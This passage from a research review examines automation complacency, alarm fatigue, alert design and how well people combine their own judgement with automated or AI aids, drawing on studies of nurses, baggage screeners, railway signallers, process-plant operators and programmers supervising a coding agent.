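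Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questions about using and monitoring automation when busy. Based on answers from 475 people online, the questions fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about monitoring it. Only the monitoring questions were significantly related to how often people said they would check a system in imagined situations. The correlation was 0.42 in size, so the monitoring score accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in those answers. Both measures came from the same survey, which tends to inflate a correlation, and nobody observed how the respondents behaved with a real system. An employer would therefore have little basis for choosing screeners or nurses by their monitoring scores.

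### Can it be right to check rarely?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, object that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several displays cannot watch them all constantly, so the best strategy is to check each one as often as its importance and its likelihood of showing a fault justify. A very reliable system needs few checks, and an operator who checks it exactly as often as needed will still miss a fault that appears between checks. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often than the best strategy requires.

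Whether an operator should check the intervals without alerts depends on how many checks it takes to find an event and how much finding one is worth. In the invented watch, the system leaves 9,415 intervals without an alert, and ten of these contain an event. An operator who searched them all as well as someone without alerts would find six of the ten, which is about 1,570 checks for each event found. If finding an event is worth the time taken by 1,000 checks, the best policy is to check none of these intervals, and an operator who misses all ten events has done nothing wrong. If it is worth the time taken by 10,000 checks, the same behaviour is a serious failure. The operator's recall on system misses is zero in both cases, so recall alone doesn't show whether the operator should have checked.

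According to Merritt and colleagues, most definitions of complacency already include some standard of this kind. Some researchers have argued that complacency can be inferred only when an error has occurred, but Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, because it partly defines complacency by the error that complacency is supposed to explain.

The objection still partly applies to the 1993 experiment. Participants whose system kept changing in reliability had a good reason to keep checking it, while those whose system was constant could learn how often it failed and check it accordingly. Every look at the automated task also took time from the two manual ones, so the lower detection rate in the constant group may have resulted partly from a reasonable strategy. Eye-tracking only partly answers the objection, because it can show that people look less at an automated task but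 not that they look too little.

A better test would be to decide in advance which checks a task requires, given how serious a miss would be, and count how many of them the operator makes. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to agree on how serious a miss is. A screener under pressure to keep a queue moving and an airport that fears a bomb may disagree widely about how much another look is worth, so the same amount of checking could be sensible by the screener's standard and far too little by the airport's.

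### Is complacency only a label?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models*. They describe complacency as a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain an accident but only replaces one broad label with another, without breaking behaviour down into parts that researchers can measure. Critics therefore cannot prove a claim of complacency wrong, and investigators can apply it to almost any accident.

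Gouraud and colleagues' 2017 review describes an accident in which the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. Calling the crew complacent does not explain why they missed the descent if the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, which defends the three concepts in its title. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physical signs and ratings, separately from how well a person performs.

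The same defence works for complacency when researchers measure monitoring separately from detection. An eye-tracker can show that an operator ignored a gauge even if nothing went wrong. Predictions about complacency can also fail, as the one about reliability and mind wandering did in the ONERA experiment, so the concept can be tested. The criticism is much stronger for accident reports, because there is usually no record of where the operators were looking or how often they should have looked.

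*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on Dekker's website, takes the criticism further. It argues that specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, tend to treat variation in human performance as a problem to remove or control, although few of their solutions would work without it. Variation is useful when, for example, an operator interrupts routine work because a reading looks odd. A rule that fixed the number of checks could discourage this while making the operator look less complacent.

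### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Alert systems differ in how much of the work they take over, which researchers call the degree of automation. One may only highlight unusual data, another may diagnose the problem, and a third may recommend a response or carry it out. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects people.

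With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system functioned normally, but they coped worse when it failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were clearest when the system selected actions as well as analysing information. By this reasoning, software that draws a box around a suspicious object leaves a baggage screener better prepared for its failures than software that selects which bags to clear.

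Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Trained operators may understand the plant well enough to cope when the automation fails, and crew members can notice what a colleague has missed. Christopher Wickens and other contributors to the meta-analysis replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

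Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) give another reason to be careful with laboratory results in *Understanding Is Key*. Participants are usually novices who have little time to get to know a system and little at stake if it fails. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced railway signallers at four British signalling centres for 90 minutes and asked how much they trusted the automation.

The signallers' system sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which delayed trains should go first. It does not show in advance which route it will choose. Signallers rarely turn it off, but they often set a route themselves or stop the system from controlling a section of track. In a pilot study, signallers who expected to intervene sat up and watched one spot on the screen with a hand on the controls. At other times, signallers sat back.

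Laboratory studies had consistently found that trust depends most on how reliable and competent the automation is, but the signallers' trust depended most on how well they understood it. Their behaviour also varied widely, even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. This suggests that a system's steady record is only one influence on how experienced people supervise it. But Balfe and colleagues observed normal work and staged no failures, so their results cannot show how many failures the signallers would have missed.

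The lumberjack effect therefore has good support in experiments, but it is uncertain how strongly it applies to trained crews. One contrary simulator study is not enough to overturn 18 experiments, though it makes it risky to assume that a nuclear operator or an intensive-care nurse will respond to more automation the way a laboratory volunteer does.

### People who supervised a coding agent

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people check a system less after it succeeds and more carefully after it fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, offer some evidence on how quickly these changes happen. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to supervise an AI agent that wrote short pieces of Python code. Each person completed six tasks in two rounds of three.

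In every round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing over the code. The checks failed for the program with the visible failure, and a comment explained what was wrong. The program with the silent defect passed, so it was much like a system miss. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

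Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had not simply accepted the result of the automatic checks, as the table shows.

| How far participants got with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did something more than run the required checks | 65 |
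| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed one of the other two defects through a general check and the other by reading the code. In one task, the agent's program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total would not be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks, so counting checks would have overstated how careful they were.

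These results do not prove that the agent made people complacent. No group wrote the code without an agent, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes participants would have caught in their own work. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, so skill clearly mattered. Some participants also chose to make less effort. One said the tasks felt unimportant and a more serious task would have deserved more checking, which is the kind of calculation Moray and Inagaki described.

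The order of the tasks gives the most direct evidence about checking after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. A single success may therefore have been enough to make people less careful again.

The 9 percent rate comes from only 11 tasks done by six people, and two more fixes would have raised it to 27 percent. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with 8 to 75 percent of participants fixing the defect, depending on the task. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

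Overall, participants fixed about 39 percent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 percent of those that came after it. This comparison is hard to interpret because everyone repeated the same order in the second round, so even defects that came before that round's visible failure came after the first round's.

Participants also saw the results for their first three programs between the rounds. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they chose the right checks more often and were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but learning of a mistake they had missed may also have had a longer-lasting effect on how people checked than being alerted to a failure by the system.

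## Do alerts make people respond faster?

Alerts usually help people notice an event sooner, but they can make the decision that follows take longer. They save the most time in continuous monitoring, where an event might otherwise go unnoticed for minutes or hours, and little time when people are already looking at what they have to judge. People tend to respond slowly when most alerts turn out not to matter, both in the laboratory and on hospital wards.

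### The parts of response time

When a system raises an alert, the time from the start of the event to the operator's action has four parts:

response time = (event onset to alert) + (alert to noticing) + (noticing to decision) + (decision to action)

Without an alert, the first two parts merge into the time the operator takes to notice the event unaided.

| Part | What makes it shorter | What makes it longer |
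|---|---|---|
| Event onset to alert | The system reacts to early signs | The system waits for stronger evidence |
| Alert to noticing | A sound or message reaches an operator who is busy elsewhere | Many other alerts compete for attention |
| Noticing to decision | The alert says what is wrong and where | The operator has to read the alert and check whether it is true |
| Decision to action | The system lists the steps to take | Its advice seems to conflict with the usual procedure |

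Suppose a patient's breathing begins to fail and the nurse checks every 30 minutes. Without a monitor, the nurse notices after 15 minutes on average and takes another minute to decide what to do. With a monitor, the alarm sounds after 20 seconds and the nurse arrives a minute later, then takes two minutes to decide because the sensor may have slipped. The nurse decides nearly 13 minutes sooner with the monitor, even though deciding takes twice as long.

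A baggage screener has much less to gain, because the image is already on the screen. A box around an object can save at most a few seconds of searching, and the screener still has to judge what is inside it. An alert saves no time if the operator has already acted, as the air traffic controllers often had when a conflict alert sounded.

### Slow responses to imprecise alerts

Getty and colleagues interrupted participants' tracking task with warnings, using bonuses and penalties to reward both accurate tracking and fast responses. Response times were short when the warnings' precision was high and mostly long when it was low. At middling to low precision, response times fell into two clusters, one short and one long, so few would be close to the average.

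The researchers concluded that participants' strategies were close to the best possible for these rewards. How fast to respond depends on precision and costs, just as whether to respond does. Delay does harm only if there is an event, so an operator who cannot tell true alerts from false ones should respond at once if

precision × cost of delay > cost of interrupting the other task

At a precision of 1 percent, delay has to be more than 100 times as costly as the interruption.

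Some hospital alarms are that imprecise. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation with a colleague. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 12.9 percent were actionable in intensive care and 1.0 percent on a general ward. About three-quarters of the intensive care alarms about patients' condition described the patient's state correctly, but most of those required no action.

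The researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where a quarter of responses took more than 22 minutes. Most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse could not tell how urgent the alarm was.

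To see whether earlier alarms affected response time, the researchers counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the two hours before each alarm. They compared three groups: fewer than 30, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. Across 647 alarms, responses in both units were slower in each higher group, and the differences were clearest among the slower responses.

This observational study was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. A busy nurse may respond slowly and also leave a loose sensor unfixed, so slow responses may cause repeated alarms as well as follow them. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of them said that being filmed made them respond faster. Filming took place only in the daytime on weekdays, and the researchers first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, so the medians may not be typical of the hospital.

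Even if earlier alarms slow nurses down, the delay may be reasonable. A nurse who has answered 30 harmless alarms from one patient has some reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. The more important question is whether nurses are also slow to reach patients who need help.

Bonafide, Localio and Holmes's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a follow-up study at the same hospital, covered 11,745 alarms, 50 of which the researchers judged critical, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The median response time for all alarms was about ten minutes, but nurses responded to the critical ones in about a minute on average. Although 50 alarms are a small sample, they suggest that nurses often recognise urgent alarms and that the typical response time is a poor guide to how quickly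 nurses respond in emergencies.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster when they were early in their shift, had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, or were reacting to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm. They were also faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, as the 2015 paper had predicted. Experienced nurses may be slower because they have heard years of harmless alarms, or because they are better at judging which alarms can wait.

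Severity labels may help staff make that judgement. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms after 132 seconds. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 additional alarms per hour when severity was high, and one second longer for every 4.8 additional alarms per hour when it was low. The two busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. If that number doubled, the same relationship would add about one second to high-severity confirmations and 25 seconds to low-severity ones. These times cannot be compared directly with those from Philadelphia, because confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient.

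### Why advice can slow a decision

In a test of quick decisions, people were sometimes faster without help. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked students to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In aided trials, an avatar above the shape suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82 percent of the time and another 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

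In the first experiment, each student worked with one avatar or none for a whole session. Students working alone gave correct answers faster than those with the unreliable avatar, and about as fast as those with the reliable one. In the second experiment, another 36 students did all three kinds of trial in random order. They were faster alone than with either avatar, although the difference from the reliable one was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. The reliable avatar did make them more accurate with difficult shapes.

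Average times can hide changes among the fast or slow responses, so the researchers also compared whole distributions. They calculated

C(t) = ln F(t without aid) / ln F(t with aid)

where F is the share of responses that people have made by time t. A value of 1 means the aid makes no difference, and a value below 1 means it slows people down. If people have given half their answers by 600 milliseconds without the aid but only 40 percent with it, C is 0.69 / 0.92, or about 0.76.

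In both experiments, people's overall efficiency with correct suggestions was not significantly different from when they worked alone. Wrong suggestions made them less efficient throughout the second experiment and for easy shapes in the first. Correct suggestions therefore saved no time to offset the delays from wrong ones. In the second experiment, people took 54 milliseconds longer with a wrong suggestion than with a correct one when the shape was difficult, and 38 milliseconds longer when it was easy.

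Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research in which people seemed to read an aid and look at the object one after the other, instead of combining the two. In the mixed trials, students may also have spent effort judging each suggestion because they could not decide how much to trust the avatar.

These results are consistent with the evidence that alerts speed up detection. The students were waiting for each shape to appear in front of them, so they noticed it almost immediately and the avatar could affect only their decision. Song and Wolfe's drivers did not know when a hazard would appear, and beeps made them respond faster when there were no false alerts. An alert shortens the total response time when it reduces the time taken to notice a problem by more than it lengthens the decision. It can save many minutes for a nurse in another room, but may save none for someone already looking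 at the evidence.

### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

Control-room systems can affect every part of the response, because they may detect a fault early and also tell the operator how to fix it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment on such support in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and the researchers divided them into four groups:

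| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No priorities | On paper | No |
| 2 | Colour-coded by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | Yes |

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports reaction, response and recovery times for 87 participants, all measured from the start of the fault. The AI support in the study detected faults early, warned of their consequences and gave a shortened list of steps suited to the situation. In the first scenario, for example, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed. Reaction time ended when the participant switched a valve to manual, response time when the participant last adjusted the valve, and recovery time when the low-pressure alarm cleared.

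| Support added | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor may overheat, with a flood of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities (group 2 v 1) | No clear difference | No clear difference | Participants held off overheating for longer |
| On-screen procedures (3 v 2) | Faster response | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI support (4 v 3) | Faster reaction and recovery | Faster reaction, response and recovery | No clear difference |

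The researchers ran nearly 100 statistical tests, so a few were likely to come out positive by chance, and the gain from on-screen procedures could be one of them. The gains from AI support in the two simpler scenarios are much too strong to be explained by chance. But group 4 received both earlier detection and shorter instructions, so the experiment cannot show which of them saved the time.

Response time meant something different in the third scenario because participants could not repair the fault themselves. It measured how long they kept the reactor from overheating, so a longer time was better. The AI group held out for somewhat less time than the group without AI, though this could be due to chance. AI support therefore showed no benefit on this measure in the scenario that put operators under the most pressure.

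Observations in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues' *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024) suggest how the AI support sometimes slowed participants down. Several did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others tried to follow the suggestion and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Some turned to it only when they realised they had no time to work through the full procedure.

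The same paper says that participants without alarm priorities were slower because they had to find the critical alarm by trial and error. The 2025 tests do not confirm this for the two simpler scenarios, where groups 1 and 2 had similar times. Priorities may matter mainly when there are many alarms to choose from.

### Shorter alerts

The wording of a spoken alert also affects how quickly people respond, because they have to listen to it. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. The screen didn't highlight the problems, but a voice assistant announced some of them. Before each scene, participants read a briefing that covered either most of the coming problems or only a few.

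One assistant announced each problem in full and in order, such as "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of speaking time. The other took the briefing into account. If the participant had reason to expect trouble with drone 3, this assistant might say only "battery low" and use the time saved for another problem.

Full alerts lasted 2.8 seconds on average and shortened ones 1.7 seconds. Participants took about 0.6 seconds longer to click on a correct number after a shortened alert ended, presumably because they had to work out which drone it referred to. But shortened alerts ended 1.1 seconds sooner, so participants clicked about half a second earlier overall. They eventually found a correct number after 95.3 percent of shortened alerts and 97.9 percent of full ones.

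Some of this speed may have come from the briefing. The assistant shortened an alert when it estimated that the participant could fill in the rest, so people were probably already better prepared for those problems. The scoring also favoured shortened alerts, since a click on any problem that matched an alert's wording counted as correct. When an alert could refer to several problems, participants were less likely to catch each one. They caught 97.3 percent of problems after full alerts but 72.7 percent after the most ambiguous ones.

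Comparing the two assistants is more useful for judging the whole approach. Participants with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8 percent of all problems, compared with 78.5 percent for those with the other assistant. In scenes where the briefing had covered few problems, their median time from the start of a problem to the correct click was also about half a second shorter. Response times did not clearly differ in scenes where the briefing had covered most problems. The adaptive assistant differed in which problems it announced as well as in how it worded them, so Das and colleagues do not credit the benefit to short wording alone. About a quarter of the other assistant's alerts named a problem that the participant had already dealt with.

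### When no alert starts the response

If the system misses an event, response time depends on when the operator next checks and whether that check reveals the problem. The hospital studies cannot measure this delay because they time responses from when an alarm sounds.

In the drone experiment, participants missed many problems when they got no specific alert. The assistant that announced problems in order had used up its speaking time before the late ones began, so it could at most play a nonspecific tone for them. Participants with this assistant caught 47.3 percent of the late problems, compared with 89.5 percent for participants with the adaptive assistant, which announced most of them. The scenes ended too soon to show how long participants would have taken to find the rest.

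A simple model gives an idea of the delay in longer watches. Suppose an operator checks at intervals of length T, and each check has a probability p of revealing an event that is under way. The first check comes T/2 after the event begins, on average, and the operator needs 1/p checks on average to find it. The average delay is therefore

T × (1/p − 1/2)

For a nurse who checks every 30 minutes and always recognises the problem, this gives an average delay of 15 minutes, as in the earlier example. In the invented watch, the operator found 60 percent of the system's misses without alerts and 30 percent with them. If the nurse's chance of recognising a problem at each check also fell from 60 to 30 percent, the average delay would rise from 35 minutes to 85. If the nurse also checked only once an hour, it would rise to 170 minutes.

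The model assumes every check is equally likely to succeed. Deterioration often becomes more obvious with time, so the longest delays would be shorter than the model predicts, although the patient would be sicker by then.

Alerts could still reduce the average delay considerably. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 emergencies, and the nurse notices those after 80 seconds each and the other ten after 85 minutes each. The average delay is just under 10 minutes. Without the monitor, it would be 35 minutes if the nurse had a 60 percent chance of recognising any emergency at each check. But the ten patients whose emergencies the monitor missed would wait 50 minutes longer, on average, than they would have without it.

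## Does a person with alerts outperform the system alone?

A person with alerts often does not outperform the system alone. In experiments, people usually detect events better with alerts than without them, but when the system detects events better than the person does, the two together tend to do worse than the system alone. The breast-screening trials provide little evidence on this because they mainly compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

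### The best possible combination

Signal detection theory sets an upper limit on what a person and a system can achieve together. Suppose each of them rates how strong the evidence for an event is, and their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other. The best way to combine the ratings is to multiply each by its source's d′ and add the results. In standard deviations, the distance between events and non-events on this combined rating is

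joint d′ = √(operator's d′² + system's d′²)

In the invented watch, the unassisted operator has a d′ of 2.85 and the system has 2.93, so the ideal d′ for the two combined is √(2.85² + 2.93²), or about 4.1. The operator with alerts reached 3.55, which is better than either alone but below the ideal.

Much of the shortfall comes from the alert itself. A yes-or-no alert discards part of the system's evidence, because the operator hears the same sound whether the evidence barely passed the threshold or was overwhelming. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best that people could do with such alerts and found a formula that comes close to it:

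joint d′ ≈ √(operator's d′² + system's d′² − 0.3 × operator's d′ × system's d′)

For the invented watch, this gives about 3.8, assuming the designer has chosen the best alert threshold for the pair. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* gives a method for a system whose threshold is already fixed. That method gives a limit of about 3.7 if the operator keeps the same view of how bad a miss is. At that limit, the operator would find 88 events with 56 false reports. The invented operator found 84 with 53, so had little room to improve.

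The limit is lower still when the person and the system tend to err on the same cases, as a screener and the software may when a weapon lies at an awkward angle. If the two sets of evidence in the invented watch had a correlation of 0.5, even perfect pooling of graded ratings would give a joint d′ of only about 3.3.

A second detector helps most when it is about as good as the first. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and a system that each have a d′ of 1 can reach a combined d′ of about 1.3 when the alerts are yes-or-no. If the system's d′ is 2, adding the same person raises it to 2.06 at most. A system with a d′ of 0.5 can raise the person's d′ from 1 to about 1.08.

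Gains this small are easily lost when a person trusts the system too much or too little. A person who trusts a good system too little makes the joint result worse than the system's own, and a person who trusts a poor system too much does worse than they would alone. Trusting a poor system too little does almost no harm, because the person is then working alone.

### How people combine an alert with their own judgement

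Researchers have proposed several accounts of how people use alerts. In one, the person examines every case but changes how much evidence they require to judge that there is a problem, depending on whether there is an alert. In another, the person judges each case independently and, when the system disagrees, defers to it at random in a certain share of cases, regardless of their own confidence. In a third, the person works out whether they or the system is more accurate and always follows the more accurate one.

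*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's results with seven strategies of this kind. In three experiments, 108 participants judged whether images made of coloured dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, 100 times alone and 100 times with an aid. The aid was right 93 percent of the time (d′ = 3), and participants knew this. Working alone, they recognised about 82 percent of the orange images and called about 14 percent of the blue ones orange.

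The aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average. The table shows how much higher or lower their d′ would have been if they had followed each strategy.

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Pool graded evidence, weighted by each source's d′ | +1.00 |
| Pool graded evidence with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion by the best amount after each yes-or-no cue | +0.69 |
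| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the more accurate of the two | +0.29 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid 93 percent of the time | +0.11 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

Participants would have done better by copying the aid's answer every time. Their sensitivity (d′) was closest to that predicted for people who side with the aid in a random 93 percent of disagreements, a strategy known as probability matching. But they cannot have been doing this, because their answers followed the aid much less closely than that strategy would require.

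Bartlett and McCarley then fitted more flexible versions of these models to the data, and two fitted about equally well. In the first, people shifted their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. In the second, people deferred to the aid at random, at individual rates that spanned the whole range from never to always. The researchers prefer the first explanation because, unlike the second, it describes a tendency that people share. A future experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how clear the images are. People who shift their criterion should overrule the aid mostly when their own evidence is strong, whereas people who defer at random should overrule it just as often when that evidence is weak.

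In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and overruled it when the number was low, but displaying the number had no measurable benefit. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

Later work found the same inefficiency elsewhere. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a test with 127 people in which performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which following the aid would have helped most. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people deciding whether two photographs showed the same face also performed about as well as expected under the least efficient strategies.

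One explanation is that people overrate themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a quality-control task and an alert system that was either better than they were (d′ = 2.6) or worse (d′ = 1.05). Students with the better system trusted it about as much as they trusted their own decisions, and they relied on it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right made them rely on it more and improved their results. But students with the worse system relied on it too much, even with the same feedback, and overconfidence alone cannot explain that. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the system as a teammate whose opinion deserves some weight, without deciding who should be responsible for what.

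This underuse of good systems looks like the opposite of automation complacency. The tasks may explain the difference. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had one image to look at and nothing else to do, so they formed their own opinion every time. In the complacency experiments, people had other work to attend to at the same time. An operator can also show both tendencies on the same shift, by rejecting true alerts after examining them and failing to examine cases that have no alert.

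### Is there a minimum reliability?

Wickens and Dixon proposed in 2007 that people are likely to do better without an aid if its reliability, the share of all its judgements that are correct, is below 70 percent. According to *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon gathered 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, and plotted the scores against the aid's reliability. The line through the scores crossed zero, the point between benefit and harm, at 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

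The figure became a rule of thumb, which Zhang and colleagues give as 70 to 75 percent. It concerns only whether a person does better with the aid than without it. A system could easily pass this test and still perform better alone than with the person.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis to find a minimum standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison without the aid, added three others, and measured the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their estimate of the crossover, 65 percent, only weakly supports the earlier one because its confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the aids' effects.

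The evidence for any crossover is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. One was the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover.

Rare events cause a further problem, because reliability counts every interval in which a system correctly stays silent as a success. The system in the invented watch is right in 95 percent of intervals, but a useless system that never raised an alert would be right in 99 percent. Rein and colleagues found this problem in the conflict software, which met the 65 percent standard when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, but failed when they counted none. They looked for a similar threshold in the precision of alerts, which does not depend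 on correct silence, but found no reliable relationship between precision and the benefit to the user.

A fixed figure also doesn't account for the person's skill. An aid that is right 70 percent of the time could help a beginner who does little better than chance, but it is of almost no use to an expert.

### When the person is better, and when the system is

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

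| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI v person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI v the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both. People identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. Their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55 percent to 69 percent with help, still below the AI's 73 percent.

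Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Meyer and Kuchar's analysis offers a simpler explanation that may also be true. If people generally give advice too little weight, they lose a lot when the system is the better judge but little when they are.

Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues could not explain most of the variation, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular alert system. The second row also overstates the loss somewhat, because it compares the human-AI system with whichever of the person or the AI alone scored higher, and luck will have raised some of those scores. The figure for tasks in which people chose between fixed options is more relevant to alerts, and there the loss was slightly larger, at −0.27. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, the person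 made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an operator with alerts does.

The person's advantage also depends on when the experiment was run. If AI systems have improved since mid-2023 on tasks where people used to outperform them, some of those tasks now belong in the fourth row instead of the third.

### Baggage screening in a subway

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested the same idea in simulated subway security screening. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, with up to nine seconds per image. Thirty percent of the bags contained one of these items. Each student worked with a system that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and knew how accurate it was.

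The students saw 100 images with binary alerts ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with graded alerts, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain classifications. The system also drew a red rectangle around anything it detected. In a third condition, the system hid the bags it classified as safe, but Zhou did not compare detection in that condition with the others.

With binary alerts, joint d′ was about 70, 41 and 11 percent higher than the system's own. The last column of the table shows values calculated with Meyer and Kuchar's formula, using Zhou's estimate that most students would have had a d′ of roughly 2 without help.

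| System correct | d′ of the system alone | d′ of students with binary alerts | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The 70 percent gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the students were much better than the weakest system to begin with. With its help they scored only about 1.8, which may be no better than they would have scored alone. Zhou describes no condition without the system, so nobody can check this. With the best system, the students scored higher than both the system alone and their own estimated score without it, which Bartlett and McCarley's participants did not do. The red rectangles may have helped, because they show where to look as well as whether there is cause for concern, and the formula does not account for the location cue.

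With the system that was right 90 percent of the time, students who saw graded alerts had a d′ of 1.87, well below the 2.56 that the system achieved alone. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and stress without adding much information. But only about 16 in every 100 bags received one of the two uncertain messages. A student who obeyed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and tossed a coin for the other 16 bags would have had a d′ of about 2.4, so the students must also have overruled some "Danger" and "Safe" messages or become careless about them.

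Each reliability group had only six students, so one or two people could have produced much of this pattern. The difference between graded and binary alerts was statistically significant at 90 percent reliability but not at 70 or 80 percent. Bartlett and McCarley found no harm from graded information with a system of similar quality. Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the system, which makes the joint results look better and removes one of the outcomes the experiment was meant to detect.

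### What a human check adds and removes

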